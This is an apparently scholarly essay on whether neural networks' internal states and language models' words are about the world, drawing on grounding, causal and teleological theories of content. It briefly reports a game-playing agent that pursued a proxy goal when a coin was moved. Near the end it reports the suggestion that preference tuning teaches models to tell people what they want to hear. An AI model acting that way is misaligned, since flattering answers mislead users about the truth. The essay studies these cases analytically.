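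His later *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat* compares ways of detecting an intruder in a greenhouse. An alarm on the door tracks whether a circuit is broken, so a burglar can avoid it by using a window. A heat-sensitive camera tracks people in more situations, but a bear might set it off. A human guard is harder to fool than either, for a reason that resembles the argument from perceptual constancy. The guard can detect a burglar from many different sights and sounds, so the guard's state tracks the burglar better than it tracks any single image or noise. A machine with several sensors could have the same advantage. But what the heat camera tracks best is still "warm thing about the size of a person", which includes some bears.

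### Symbols, sensors and Searle's robot

A more elaborate machine might contain a symbol for dogs, linked to other symbols for animals and barking. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his comparison to someone who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written in Chinese. They can look up a word, but will find only more Chinese words in its definition. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's point with the example of a book, saying that the symbols in it mean nothing to the book.

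Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to sensors. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed three stages:

1. An object's effect on the sensors produces an "iconic" representation, which is a transformed copy of that effect.
2. The system reduces this copy to a "categorical" representation, which keeps what it needs to identify the object.
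3. The categorical representation grounds an elementary symbol, and the system can combine such symbols into others.

A robot that had grounded its symbols for dogs and spots could form a symbol for spotted dogs before it encountered one. *Vector Grounding?*, a post on Harnad's blog, describes a word such as "apples" as directly grounded for someone who can recognize and handle apples. Most words don't need to be grounded directly, but at least some must be.

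This explains how a symbol could connect to the world, but not why it is about one of its causes rather than another. A robot that can pick out apples may also pick out wax apples, and fruit affects its sensors only through light. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) similarly argues that Harnad's problem concerns physical reference and that no proposed solution explains aboutness. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) considers Harnad's problem badly posed because it starts with symbols supplied by a designer. This criticism is fair if a robot can develop its own internal states in response to its sensors, but what those states are about would still need explaining.

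Searle had already argued that sensors would not help. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese characters to other characters. The answers he passes out are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program.

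Some critics at Yale replied to Searle's Chinese Room argument that a computer inside a robot would be different, because a television camera would supply its input and its output would move the robot's arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as a causal theory of meaning, on which symbols need causal relations to the things they apply to. Searle answered that the man in the room could sit inside the robot too. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some that he passed out would work the motors, but he would not know this. He would process more characters but understand no more than before.

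Searle's answer does not refute a causal theory. On such a theory, a state's content depends on its connections to the world, whether or not any part of the system knows about them. In a brain, for example, no neuron knows that dogs cause D. The man is a component of the robot, so his ignorance is weak evidence about what the robot's states represent. When other critics said that the whole room understands Chinese, Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. That reply is weaker against the robot, because the man can't memorize its camera and motors.

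Searle also thought that causes matter, but he held that brains produce intentionality through their own physical and chemical properties, which a computer running the same program need not share. He allowed that other materials might have the same power. Causal theorists look instead at how a system's surroundings act on it, and Searle gives little reason to think this could not produce simple contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* raises the possibility of a robot that has a dog's desires and beliefs but doesn't understand language. If such a robot is possible, answering questions in Chinese is a poor test of whether any of a system's states are about anything.

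### How training could create functions

The thermostat's function came from its designer, but nobody designs most of the states inside a neural network. Suppose a network has to distinguish photographs of dogs and cats. One unit responds to a dog's shape and another to the texture of its fur. For every dog photograph, the shape unit's activation is 1 and the texture unit's is 2. For every cat photograph, both are 0. The network's output is the weighted sum of the two activations, and it should be 1 for dogs and 0 for cats.

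Suppose both weights start at 0. A common training method changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation of its unit, so the weight for texture grows twice as fast. The weights settle at 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for texture, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The output now tracks dogs because training kept the changes that reduced the error. On many teleological theories, this kind of history gives a state a function.

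Training a network is more like animal learning than natural selection. Natural selection acts on differences between organisms over many generations, while a training algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight in a single network. A theorist who agrees with Dretske that learning gave a function to a state in his lever-pressing rat has no obvious reason to deny that training can do the same for a state in a network. A network whose random starting weights happened to be exactly right would be in the same position as Swampman, since nothing would have selected those weights.

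However, people label the photographs according to what they think each one shows, and Fodor had objected that Dretske could not rely on what a teacher intends. Developers do assign a meaning to the network's output, and could have used 1 for cats instead of dogs. But nobody decided that a particular unit should respond to fur, and often nobody knows that it does. The training algorithm uses the labels only as numbers. If the labelers had mistaken every fox for a dog, training would have favored weights that make the network respond to both animals, whatever the labelers intended.

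The intentions of the shepherds who bred sheepdogs help explain why the dogs are good at following sheep, but the dogs' visual states can still be about sheep. Similarly, people's intentions can shape a network's history without assigning content to its internal states. This defense is reasonable if the aim is to explain what networks represent, given that people already have thoughts, but it would be circular as an explanation of how anything came to represent anything. Training also does not always need labels. A robot could learn to find its charger from changes in its battery level. Although a designer chose that signal, the battery charges only if the robot reaches the charger.

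Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defends a general version of this approach in his 2023 essay *Teleosemantics!*, proposing that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a town and not the reverse, which statistics cannot explain because the two carry the same amount of information about each other. The map is about the town because someone adjusted it to fit the town. In the same way, training adjusts the network's weights to fit the photographs without changing the photographs.

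But more than one process may be involved. In a later essay, *Meaning and agency*, Demski accepts that a word can have different meanings relative to different processes, as "theory" does for scientists and for other people. Suppose labelers regularly mistake foxes for dogs. Training optimizes the network's output to match their labels, while the labelers try to match the labels to the animals. When the network then classifies a fox as a dog, its output is correct relative to the training process but mistaken relative to the labeling process.

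### Elephant skin on a cat

Armstrong gives the example of a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs, whose output could mean "cat" or "black". He thinks the question of which one it means has no real meaning as long as every cat is black and nothing else is, and that we need a white cat or a black dog to separate the two. This seems too strong, because one network might respond to ears and another to color, and they would then differ during training even if they gave the same answers. New pictures are still a good way to discover such differences.

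Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks classify images by shape or by texture. These networks apply the same small filters all over an image, and the ones tested had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network called ResNet-50.

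Much of the difference came from training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same type of network on pictures with textures replaced by those of random paintings, it classified by shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide, and its top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. Texture and other small details were therefore enough for most of the original task.

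Later work complicates this result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the mixed pictures also filled the background and sometimes included bits of shape. People had answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one type of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a ResNet-50 kept:

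| Change to the picture | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% |
| Nine large patches shuffled | 83% |
| Thirty-six small patches shuffled | 28% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an ear. When small patches of the pictures were shuffled, people kept 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. Among the models tested, those trained on pictures together with text came closest to people.

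The two experiments may not conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that one measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and the other measures how much worse it does without one of them. A network could follow texture when the two disagree and still manage with shape alone. The paper adds that smoothing and shuffling may destroy different amounts of useful information, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

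Let E be the state that leads the original ResNet-50 to answer "elephant". During training, elephants, their shape and their skin nearly always appeared together. Suppose that E responds mainly to skin, as Geirhos and colleagues thought. The theories then disagree about the cat with an elephant's skin:

- On Dretske's account of learning, what would have triggered E during training counts as well as what did. The strange cat would have triggered it, so E covers anything with that skin and is correct.
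- On Neander's theory, E represents what the system has the function of responding to. If that is the skin, E is correct.
- On Rupert's theory, if it applies to networks, only actual causes and natural kinds count. Elephants are the best candidate, so E is mistaken.
- On Millikan's theory, E represents the condition that made the answer "elephant" successful. The skin alone did not do that, so E is mistaken.

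On Fodor's theory, what E means depends on which experiment we believe. If elephants trigger E only through their skin, E means the skin. If their shape can also trigger E independently, there may be no single link on which the others depend, in which case his conditions give E no content.

Millikan's theory also leaves more than one candidate for what the system's answer is about. In training, the answer "elephant" succeeded when there was an elephant in front of the camera, when the picture showed an elephant, and when a person had labeled the picture "elephant", and these nearly always went together. A theorist who says the answer is about the animal has to explain why the purpose of training was to track elephants rather than to predict labels. The answer may be clearer for a robot that has to avoid elephants, because only a real elephant can knock it over.

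### A coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues (2022) created a similar conflict for a program that learned to play a video game. During training, the program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program still ran to the right.

The training record fits "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" equally well. The program also may not have needed a state about either, since it could have learned to move right and jump over obstacles without tracking the coin's position. The failure alone does not show that the program misrepresented the coin, because it might have represented the coin correctly but not used that representation. Such an unused state would count as a representation on the most permissive notion Baker and colleagues describe, which requires only that the state carry information,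 but not on the strictest, which requires the system to use it.

Suppose a state makes the program run right. Running right succeeded because the coin was there, so on Millikan's theory the state means roughly that the coin is to the right, which is false once the coin has moved. Papineau's account of desires similarly implies that a state with the function of getting the program to the coin is a desire for the coin, even while the program runs away from it. This is like saying that the kimu climb the hill to avoid predators they may never have seen. If we go by what the program responds to, the state might be about the right-hand end, or just the direction of movement, and it need not be false.

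The two approaches may explain different things. The reward explains why the state is there and why it makes sense to call the run to the right a failure. To predict what the program will do next, such as whether it will collect a coin on the left, we need to know what the state responds to.

### Agreement between one system and another

A person who relies on a classifier may care more about whether to trust it than about which theory is right. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats grounding as a practical question. Suppose two people each estimate how many people are in a room, and only one of them is inside. The person outside would normally adopt the insider's estimate, but not if poor lighting had made the insider mistake a robot for a person. Armstrong counts a system's state as well grounded, from an observer's point of view, to the extent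 that the observer can rely on it in this way.

In *Meaning and agency*, Demski gives a similar idea a mathematical form. Let P₁ be the observer's probabilities and P₂ the system's. The observer treats P₂(X) as a belief about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

For example, suppose a ranger learns that a camera's classifier is 90% confident that there is an elephant, and becomes 90% confident too. If the ranger then reads about the cats with elephant skin and starts to discount the classifier's answers, the condition no longer holds, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The condition is a sensible account of when to rely on a system, but as a theory of content it would make what the classifier represents depend on the ranger. It also refers to the ranger's beliefs, so it doesn't meet Fodor's requirement.

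Some researchers have compared AI systems with one another instead. According to Landau and Keren, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if one model processes images and the other processes text. For example, an image model might have similar activations for pictures of a dog and a wolf and very different ones for a picture of a teapot, and a language model might show the same pattern for descriptions of them. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging because they approximate a single underlying reality.

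Landau and Keren object that similar patterns of activation do not determine what the states represent. They also report that much of the agreement disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the larger number of accidental correlations in bigger models, although some local similarities remained. Even complete agreement would leave the disjunction problem unsolved. Two image models that relied on elephant skin would both group the strange cat with elephants, whether their states were about elephants or only about elephant skin.

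## Whether a language model's words refer through the people who wrote its text

A camera gives a network some contact with elephants, even if that contact doesn't settle what the network's states are about. A language model that has received only text has no such contact, but many of the people who wrote the text have seen elephants. Some philosophers think this is enough for the model's word "elephant" to refer to elephants, whatever its internal states are like.

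Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants have said nothing. If a language model produces the sentence, its "Peano" could refer to Peano, as Luke's does, or to no one, like the ants'. Mandelkern and Linzen ask this only about the model's words, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

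### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Suppose Luke has read nothing about Peano except that one false sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

Saul Kripke gave a different account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone gives a person a name, perhaps at a baptism. Others learn the name from those present and pass it on, and each new speaker refers to the same person as the speaker before. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because it is the latest link in a chain that leads back to him. Luke doesn't need to know anything about the chain. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Peano's contemporaries called him "Georg Kreisel" and that later writers renamed him "Peano." Luke would still refer to Peano by that name,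 even if he wrongly believed that Peano's contemporaries had used it.

Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose rivers contain a different liquid called XYZ, supports a similar view of words for kinds of stuff. Even before anyone knew chemistry, a visitor from Earth could truly have said in English that there was no water on Twin Earth, and a visitor from Twin Earth could truly have said in their language that there was no "water" on Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that when chemists found out what water was made of, they made a discovery about water and did not, as one might object, change the word's meaning. The two communities' words refer to different things because each word developed around a different liquid.

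Putnam also considered people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. Putnam explained this partly by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever trees the experts apply it to.

### The case for language models

A skeptic may argue that a language model receives only strings of symbols, whose shape and order do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the point about shape and order, but deny that the strings are only shapes, because people wrote them and used the words in them to refer to things. If a model learns from the same sentence that Luke read and then produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", its use of "Peano" traces back to Peano in much the same way as Luke's.

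They also imagine a man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. This is a good reason to think that a speaker's words can refer even if text is the speaker's only contact with the world. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so the example does not show that the words of a system without wants could refer.

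Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models' words refer depends on whether models belong to a community of speakers. They take models' fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that models do belong, but they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. The evidence is weak, because a skilled mimic would converse in the same way. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also uses Kripke's theory to argue that models' names refer. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that this strategy is needlessly controversial.

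Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that existing theories of reference depend too much on features of human psychology. They proposed that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Suppose that a model's training text contains 1,000 sentences with the name "Peano", of which 940 go back to the mathematician and 60 to a restaurant. On this view, the model's "Peano" denotes the mathematician, even if most of the 940 sentences are false.

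Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that some names have no dominant source. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of what a model learned about the name, the model would be referring to the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. A defender could answer that the name in this conversation came from the customer or the bank's records, and that we should trace each use of a name separately. Kripke's theory allows separate tracing more easily than a principle about training does.

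### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument on the other side in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. A does not notice the switch during small talk. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to build a defense out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

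According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Bender and Koller understood form as anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone.

Part of the example concerns what such a system can do, and that part is out of date. Current language models can usually suggest ways of dealing with a bear, because people have written a lot about bears. Even before that, researchers disagreed about whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language processing researchers agreed that it could, in some nontrivial sense.

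Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn what words mean, not whether the words it produces could refer, and the two questions can have different answers. When Bender and Koller's octopus sends the word "coconut", the word traces back to coconuts through the islanders, just as "beech" traces back to beeches when someone who can't recognize one says it. But that person at least knows that a beech is a tree and that "beech" is a word. The octopus may not even know that the signals are language. This makes it harder to regard the octopus as a member of the islanders' community, as the causal argument requires.

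Others reply that meaning may not require reference at all. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these from text. This view seems best suited to logical words such as "and", whose inference rules a model could follow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false. On their view, the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the sentences that "and" connects already have meaning.

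### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Twin Earth suggests that a word's history explains what it refers to. Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone does not generally explain reference. He relies on Peter Lipton's theory of explanation, on which we explain why one thing happened and not another by citing a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. For example, only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and only one in ten of them get it. If John has paresis and José does not, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis.

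The history of the word "water" explains why it refers on Earth to H₂O rather than XYZ, because only H₂O played a part in that history. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so oxygen is part of the word's history too.

One could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O but not to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of drinking water, and that even in the laboratory they use it with varying strictness. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept water that would be unsuitable for a study sensitive to isotopes. We would have to say which of these uses other speakers defer to, which is difficult without mentioning what the speakers have in mind.

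This resembles the problem of why a thought is about a dog and not the pattern on the retina, and it concerns human speakers as much as language models. A defender of the models can therefore say that the model takes over our word "water", which already refers to H₂O, whatever makes it do so. The defender then has to use history to explain only how the reference passes from us to the model. Ostertag accepts that reference could in principle pass this way if models had the right intentions, or if such intentions were unnecessary.

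### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they learned it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, the aardvark's name would not refer to the emperor, even though he had learned it from people who were talking about the emperor. Putnam set a similar requirement, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

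Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention needed to refer must be very modest, because children refer to things without being able to explain what reference or a community of speakers is. An implicit tendency to use words as the community does may be enough, and whether models have one is an open question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's words do not refer through the people who wrote its text. In their example, a woman called Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the baseball bat. Most people would still say that her statement was false, so what her word referred to depended on what she intended. They extend the argument to all words, because any sounds or marks could have endlessly many meanings, and speakers need intentions and beliefs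 to connect their words to one set of conventions rather than another.

These intentions can be implicit. When Sita says "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that nothing similar happens in a language model, and they are not equally good:

- Models receive tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. But speech does not reach an infant neatly divided into words either.
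- The letters "bat" get the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the first step. The model then adjusts the numbers to fit the surrounding words, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its numbers stand for words. But nothing tells a neuron whether its signals come from the eye or the ear.
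- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any intentions it has are about tokens. This is their best reason, but it depends on what training gives a model's internal states the function of doing.

They attribute the impression that models say things to a kind of pretense. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. The reader interprets the chatbot as if it were a competent speaker, much as someone might interpret the ants' trail. This explains how the reader chooses an interpretation, but not why the resulting statement is so often true, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in the ants' case.

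*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) considers the view that a model's words have derivative meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. A model rearranges text instead of copying it, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that its output depends on whether the text it learned from was intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining people who write the same sentences as we do but mean very different things by them. A model trained on their writing would be identical to one trained on ours, which suggests that the model does not respond to meaning itself. However, this is not an objection to inherited reference, because Putnam's Earth and Twin Earth speakers may also be alike internally in every relevant way while referring to different liquids.

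Names that a model invents are harder to explain for any theory on which its words inherit their reference from the training text. Suppose that someone describes a stray cat and a chatbot replies, "Let's call her Biscuit. Biscuit should see a vet." Nobody who wrote the training text used "Biscuit" for this cat, so the model had no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation of such cases is that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That conclusion relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if attributing them explains its behavior well. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead traces the meaning of a model's output to the intentions of the model's designers.

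### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that Kripke's and Putnam's examples cover only names and words for natural kinds. "Democracy" and "love" do not trace back to any object. "Here" refers to a place near the speaker, and it is unclear where a language model is. A causal theorist can accept this limit, since causal theories of thought have much the same one.

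Baggio and Murphy mainly object that words do not refer, even when people write them. People refer, with the help of concepts and intentions, and words only prompt a reader to construct an interpretation. Luke's message might have come from a virus on the phone, and the reader would see the same marks. They conclude that the difference between Luke and the ants lies in the reader's assumptions. But two cases can differ even when a reader cannot tell them apart, just as a perfectly forged signature is still a forgery because of who wrote it.

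They also recognize a problem with their view. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, and its "Peano" refers to nobody, it is difficult to say that the sentence is false. They suggest that the sentence can be about what it would be about if a person had written it, although the model cannot refer to that subject. People can then check a model's summary of research on electrons, but what the summary is about depends on what its words mean in human language.

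### Public meaning without thoughts

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) bases a theory on models' dependence on the people who wrote their text. He doubts that models have thoughts, but argues that we should use theories of language to judge whether their words have meaning. Speakers use a system of words that already have meanings, and a model may be able to use it too.

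Grindrod first adapts an account by Gareth Evans, who had used the name "Madagascar" to criticize Kripke. The name once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, and it came to refer to the island even though he intended to use it as others did. Evans later distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognize the thing named and add new information about it, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to him when we use it. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all the names they use.

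Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, partly to settle which of several people a shared name refers to. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle what a word refers to instead. For example, if a chatbot mentions a bat and then describes what it eats, "bat" refers to the animal.

His other proposal draws on Ruth Millikan, who treats words much like the beaver's tail splash. People keep repeating a word because it helps speakers and hearers, and its meaning comes from that history rather than from a thought accompanying each use. A new use belongs to the history if the word's function helps explain why that use occurred. This excludes the ants, whose trail is a coincidence. Grindrod argues that it includes a large language model, because the model has learned the circumstances in which people use a word, but excludes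 a program that only picks the word most likely to follow the previous one. The boundary is not obvious, because the simpler program also repeats words that people have found useful. Grindrod acknowledges that a word's function explains a model's use of it in a different way from a person's.

The proposal also has to allow for names that people learn from models. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's meanings change when models' output becomes part of its language. Suppose a student first sees the name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot's word refers to nobody, the student has no earlier speaker in that conversation to take the reference from. Yet the student could surely then ask a teacher about Peano. Grindrod can say that the chatbot passed the name on. Someone who agrees with Kripke could say that the student intends to use the name as mathematicians do, and the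 chatbot only supplied the spelling.

### What reference in the words implies about the model

If Grindrod is right, a model can produce a true sentence about Peano without having any state about Peano, just as a printed page can contain such a sentence. The stronger the argument that reference depends on a word's public history, the less we can infer from the word about what happens inside the model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly points out that inherited reference does not explain what internal organization would let that reference guide a model's behavior.

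Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words are meaningless because it lacks the intentions that speech requires, its internal states might still be about something. A toad has no such intentions, but the cells that fire when a worm goes by may still represent something. The two questions are closely connected only if Kripke's requirement applies to models, because then we would need to know what a model's internal states are about before we could say whether its words refer.

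## Whether states trained on text are about the world or about text

A language model trained only on text might have a pattern of activations, T, that occurs whenever it processes a passage about a town called Ash. The town is an indirect cause of T. People visited Ash and wrote about it, so the word "Ash" came to appear near some words more often than near others. Training adjusted the model's weights to fit those frequencies, and the weights and the current passage together produce T. T could be about the town, people's beliefs about it, or how the word "Ash" occurs in text.

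This is the distality problem again, with text in place of the pattern on the retina. Ash can affect T only through text, so T is tied at least as closely to something in the text as to the town. If enough writers described an imaginary town in enough detail, the model would have a state much like T even though no such town existed. The causal chain from Ash to T also runs through what writers think about Ash. Vision has no such link, since the light from a dog doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about dogs.

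The answer from perceptual constancy has a counterpart here. "Ash", "the town just west of Birch" and a sentence in French might all produce T, and they seem to have the town in common. But they also have in common writers' shared beliefs about the town, which are a nearer cause of T than the town itself.

### How word counts can mirror a map

Text carries a good deal of information about where places are, and a model could learn a map from it. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, encodes geographic space and calendar time in its activations.

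Suppose three towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, lie in that order on a straight road. Ash is 20 km from Birch and Birch is 30 km from Cedar, so Ash is 50 km from Cedar. People travel and trade more between nearby towns, so they mention those towns together more often. For simplicity, suppose the number of sentences that name two towns is 6,000 divided by the distance between them in kilometres. Then 300 sentences name Ash and Birch, 200 name Birch and Cedar, and 120 name Ash and Cedar.

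Someone who had only the counts, and knew that they are inversely proportional to distance, could calculate that the distances are in the ratio 1/300 to 1/200 to 1/120, which is 2 to 3 to 5. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the towns fit on a line with Birch in the middle. The counts don't give the scale of the map or show which end of the road is which.

A model could use the same pattern to predict words. Suppose it stores one number for each town, 0 for Ash, 2 for Birch and 5 for Cedar, and gives a town a higher probability the closer its number is to that of the town already named. If a sentence has named Birch and will name one other town, Ash is 2 away and Cedar is 3 away, so the model gives Ash a probability of 60% and Cedar 40%. These figures are right, because Ash is the other town in 300 of the 500 sentences that name Birch and another town.

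The three numbers mirror the road, but this doesn't settle what they represent, because they also mirror the departures of three trains that leave at noon, two o'clock and five o'clock. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a mapping between internal states and the world does not show that the states represent the world, since models with similar internal geometries may be sensitive to different properties of their input. A causal theorist can exclude the trains because they had no part in producing the numbers, but can't exclude the text this way, because it did have a part and the numbers mirror it too.

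The two candidates for what the numbers represent differ if the counts stop matching distances along the road. Suppose Ash and Cedar have rival football teams, so 300 sentences now name them together instead of 120. Numbers that fitted the new counts would put Cedar as close to Ash as Birch is. This would be wrong if the numbers represent distances, but right if they represent how often the names occur together. On a theory that a state represents whatever it resembles most closely, the numbers would be about the text.

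### The vector grounding problem

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that a model's states can be about the world all the same. They circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks, which work with vectors, or lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors can be about things outside language without a person interpreting them. They leave aside whether models understand anything, and distinguish five things that people have called grounding:

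- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as a dog.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to other representations that come from the senses or guide movement, such as a visual image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects one word or concept to others, such as "dog" to "pet".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
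- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog, as Harnad proposed, doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs, and the same question arises for entries in a database. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Cojocariu argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

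*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that content is more basic than understanding. Cells in the visual cortex, for instance, may represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives two conditions for referential grounding, which come from teleological theories:

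1. The state stands in a suitable causal relation to something in the world and carries information about it.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition alone would make representations far too common and leave no room for error.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text satisfies the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model is one more link in that chain of communication. In a 2026 post about the paper, they concede that a model differs substantially from animals because it depends entirely on such links. The uranium comparison shows that an indirect connection can be enough, but not that T is about the town, because T also carries information about the text. The argument therefore rests on the second condition.

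To show that a model can meet the second condition, they distinguish a state's proximate function from its ultimate one. A heart contracts to move blood around the body. Similarly, a state might help a model describe the world accurately by helping it predict the next token.

### Training on what people prefer

Their main example is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. One method trains a second model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another directly makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

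Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" sometimes with "Sydney" and sometimes with "Canberra". Raters whose only instruction is to choose the more accurate answer choose "Canberra", and training strengthens the states that led to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states now have the function of tracking a fact about Australia, so the states misrepresent if they later lead to a false answer. A model that often makes things up can still have states with this function, because a state can have a function without always performing it successfully.

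Grindrod objects that preference tuning is probably too small a part of training to make the difference between having content and lacking it, because models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether its states have content, since very simple animals have states with content. This is a good reply, and a state that existed before preference tuning could gain a new function from it, as a penguin's flippers did from swimming. However, the argument covers only subjects on which raters preferred accurate answers.

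It is less clear that preference tuning rewards accuracy itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give an initial reason for doubt, which is that this stage trains models to tell people what they want to hear. If all the raters wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that led the model to answer "Sydney". These states might therefore have the function of tracking what raters believe.

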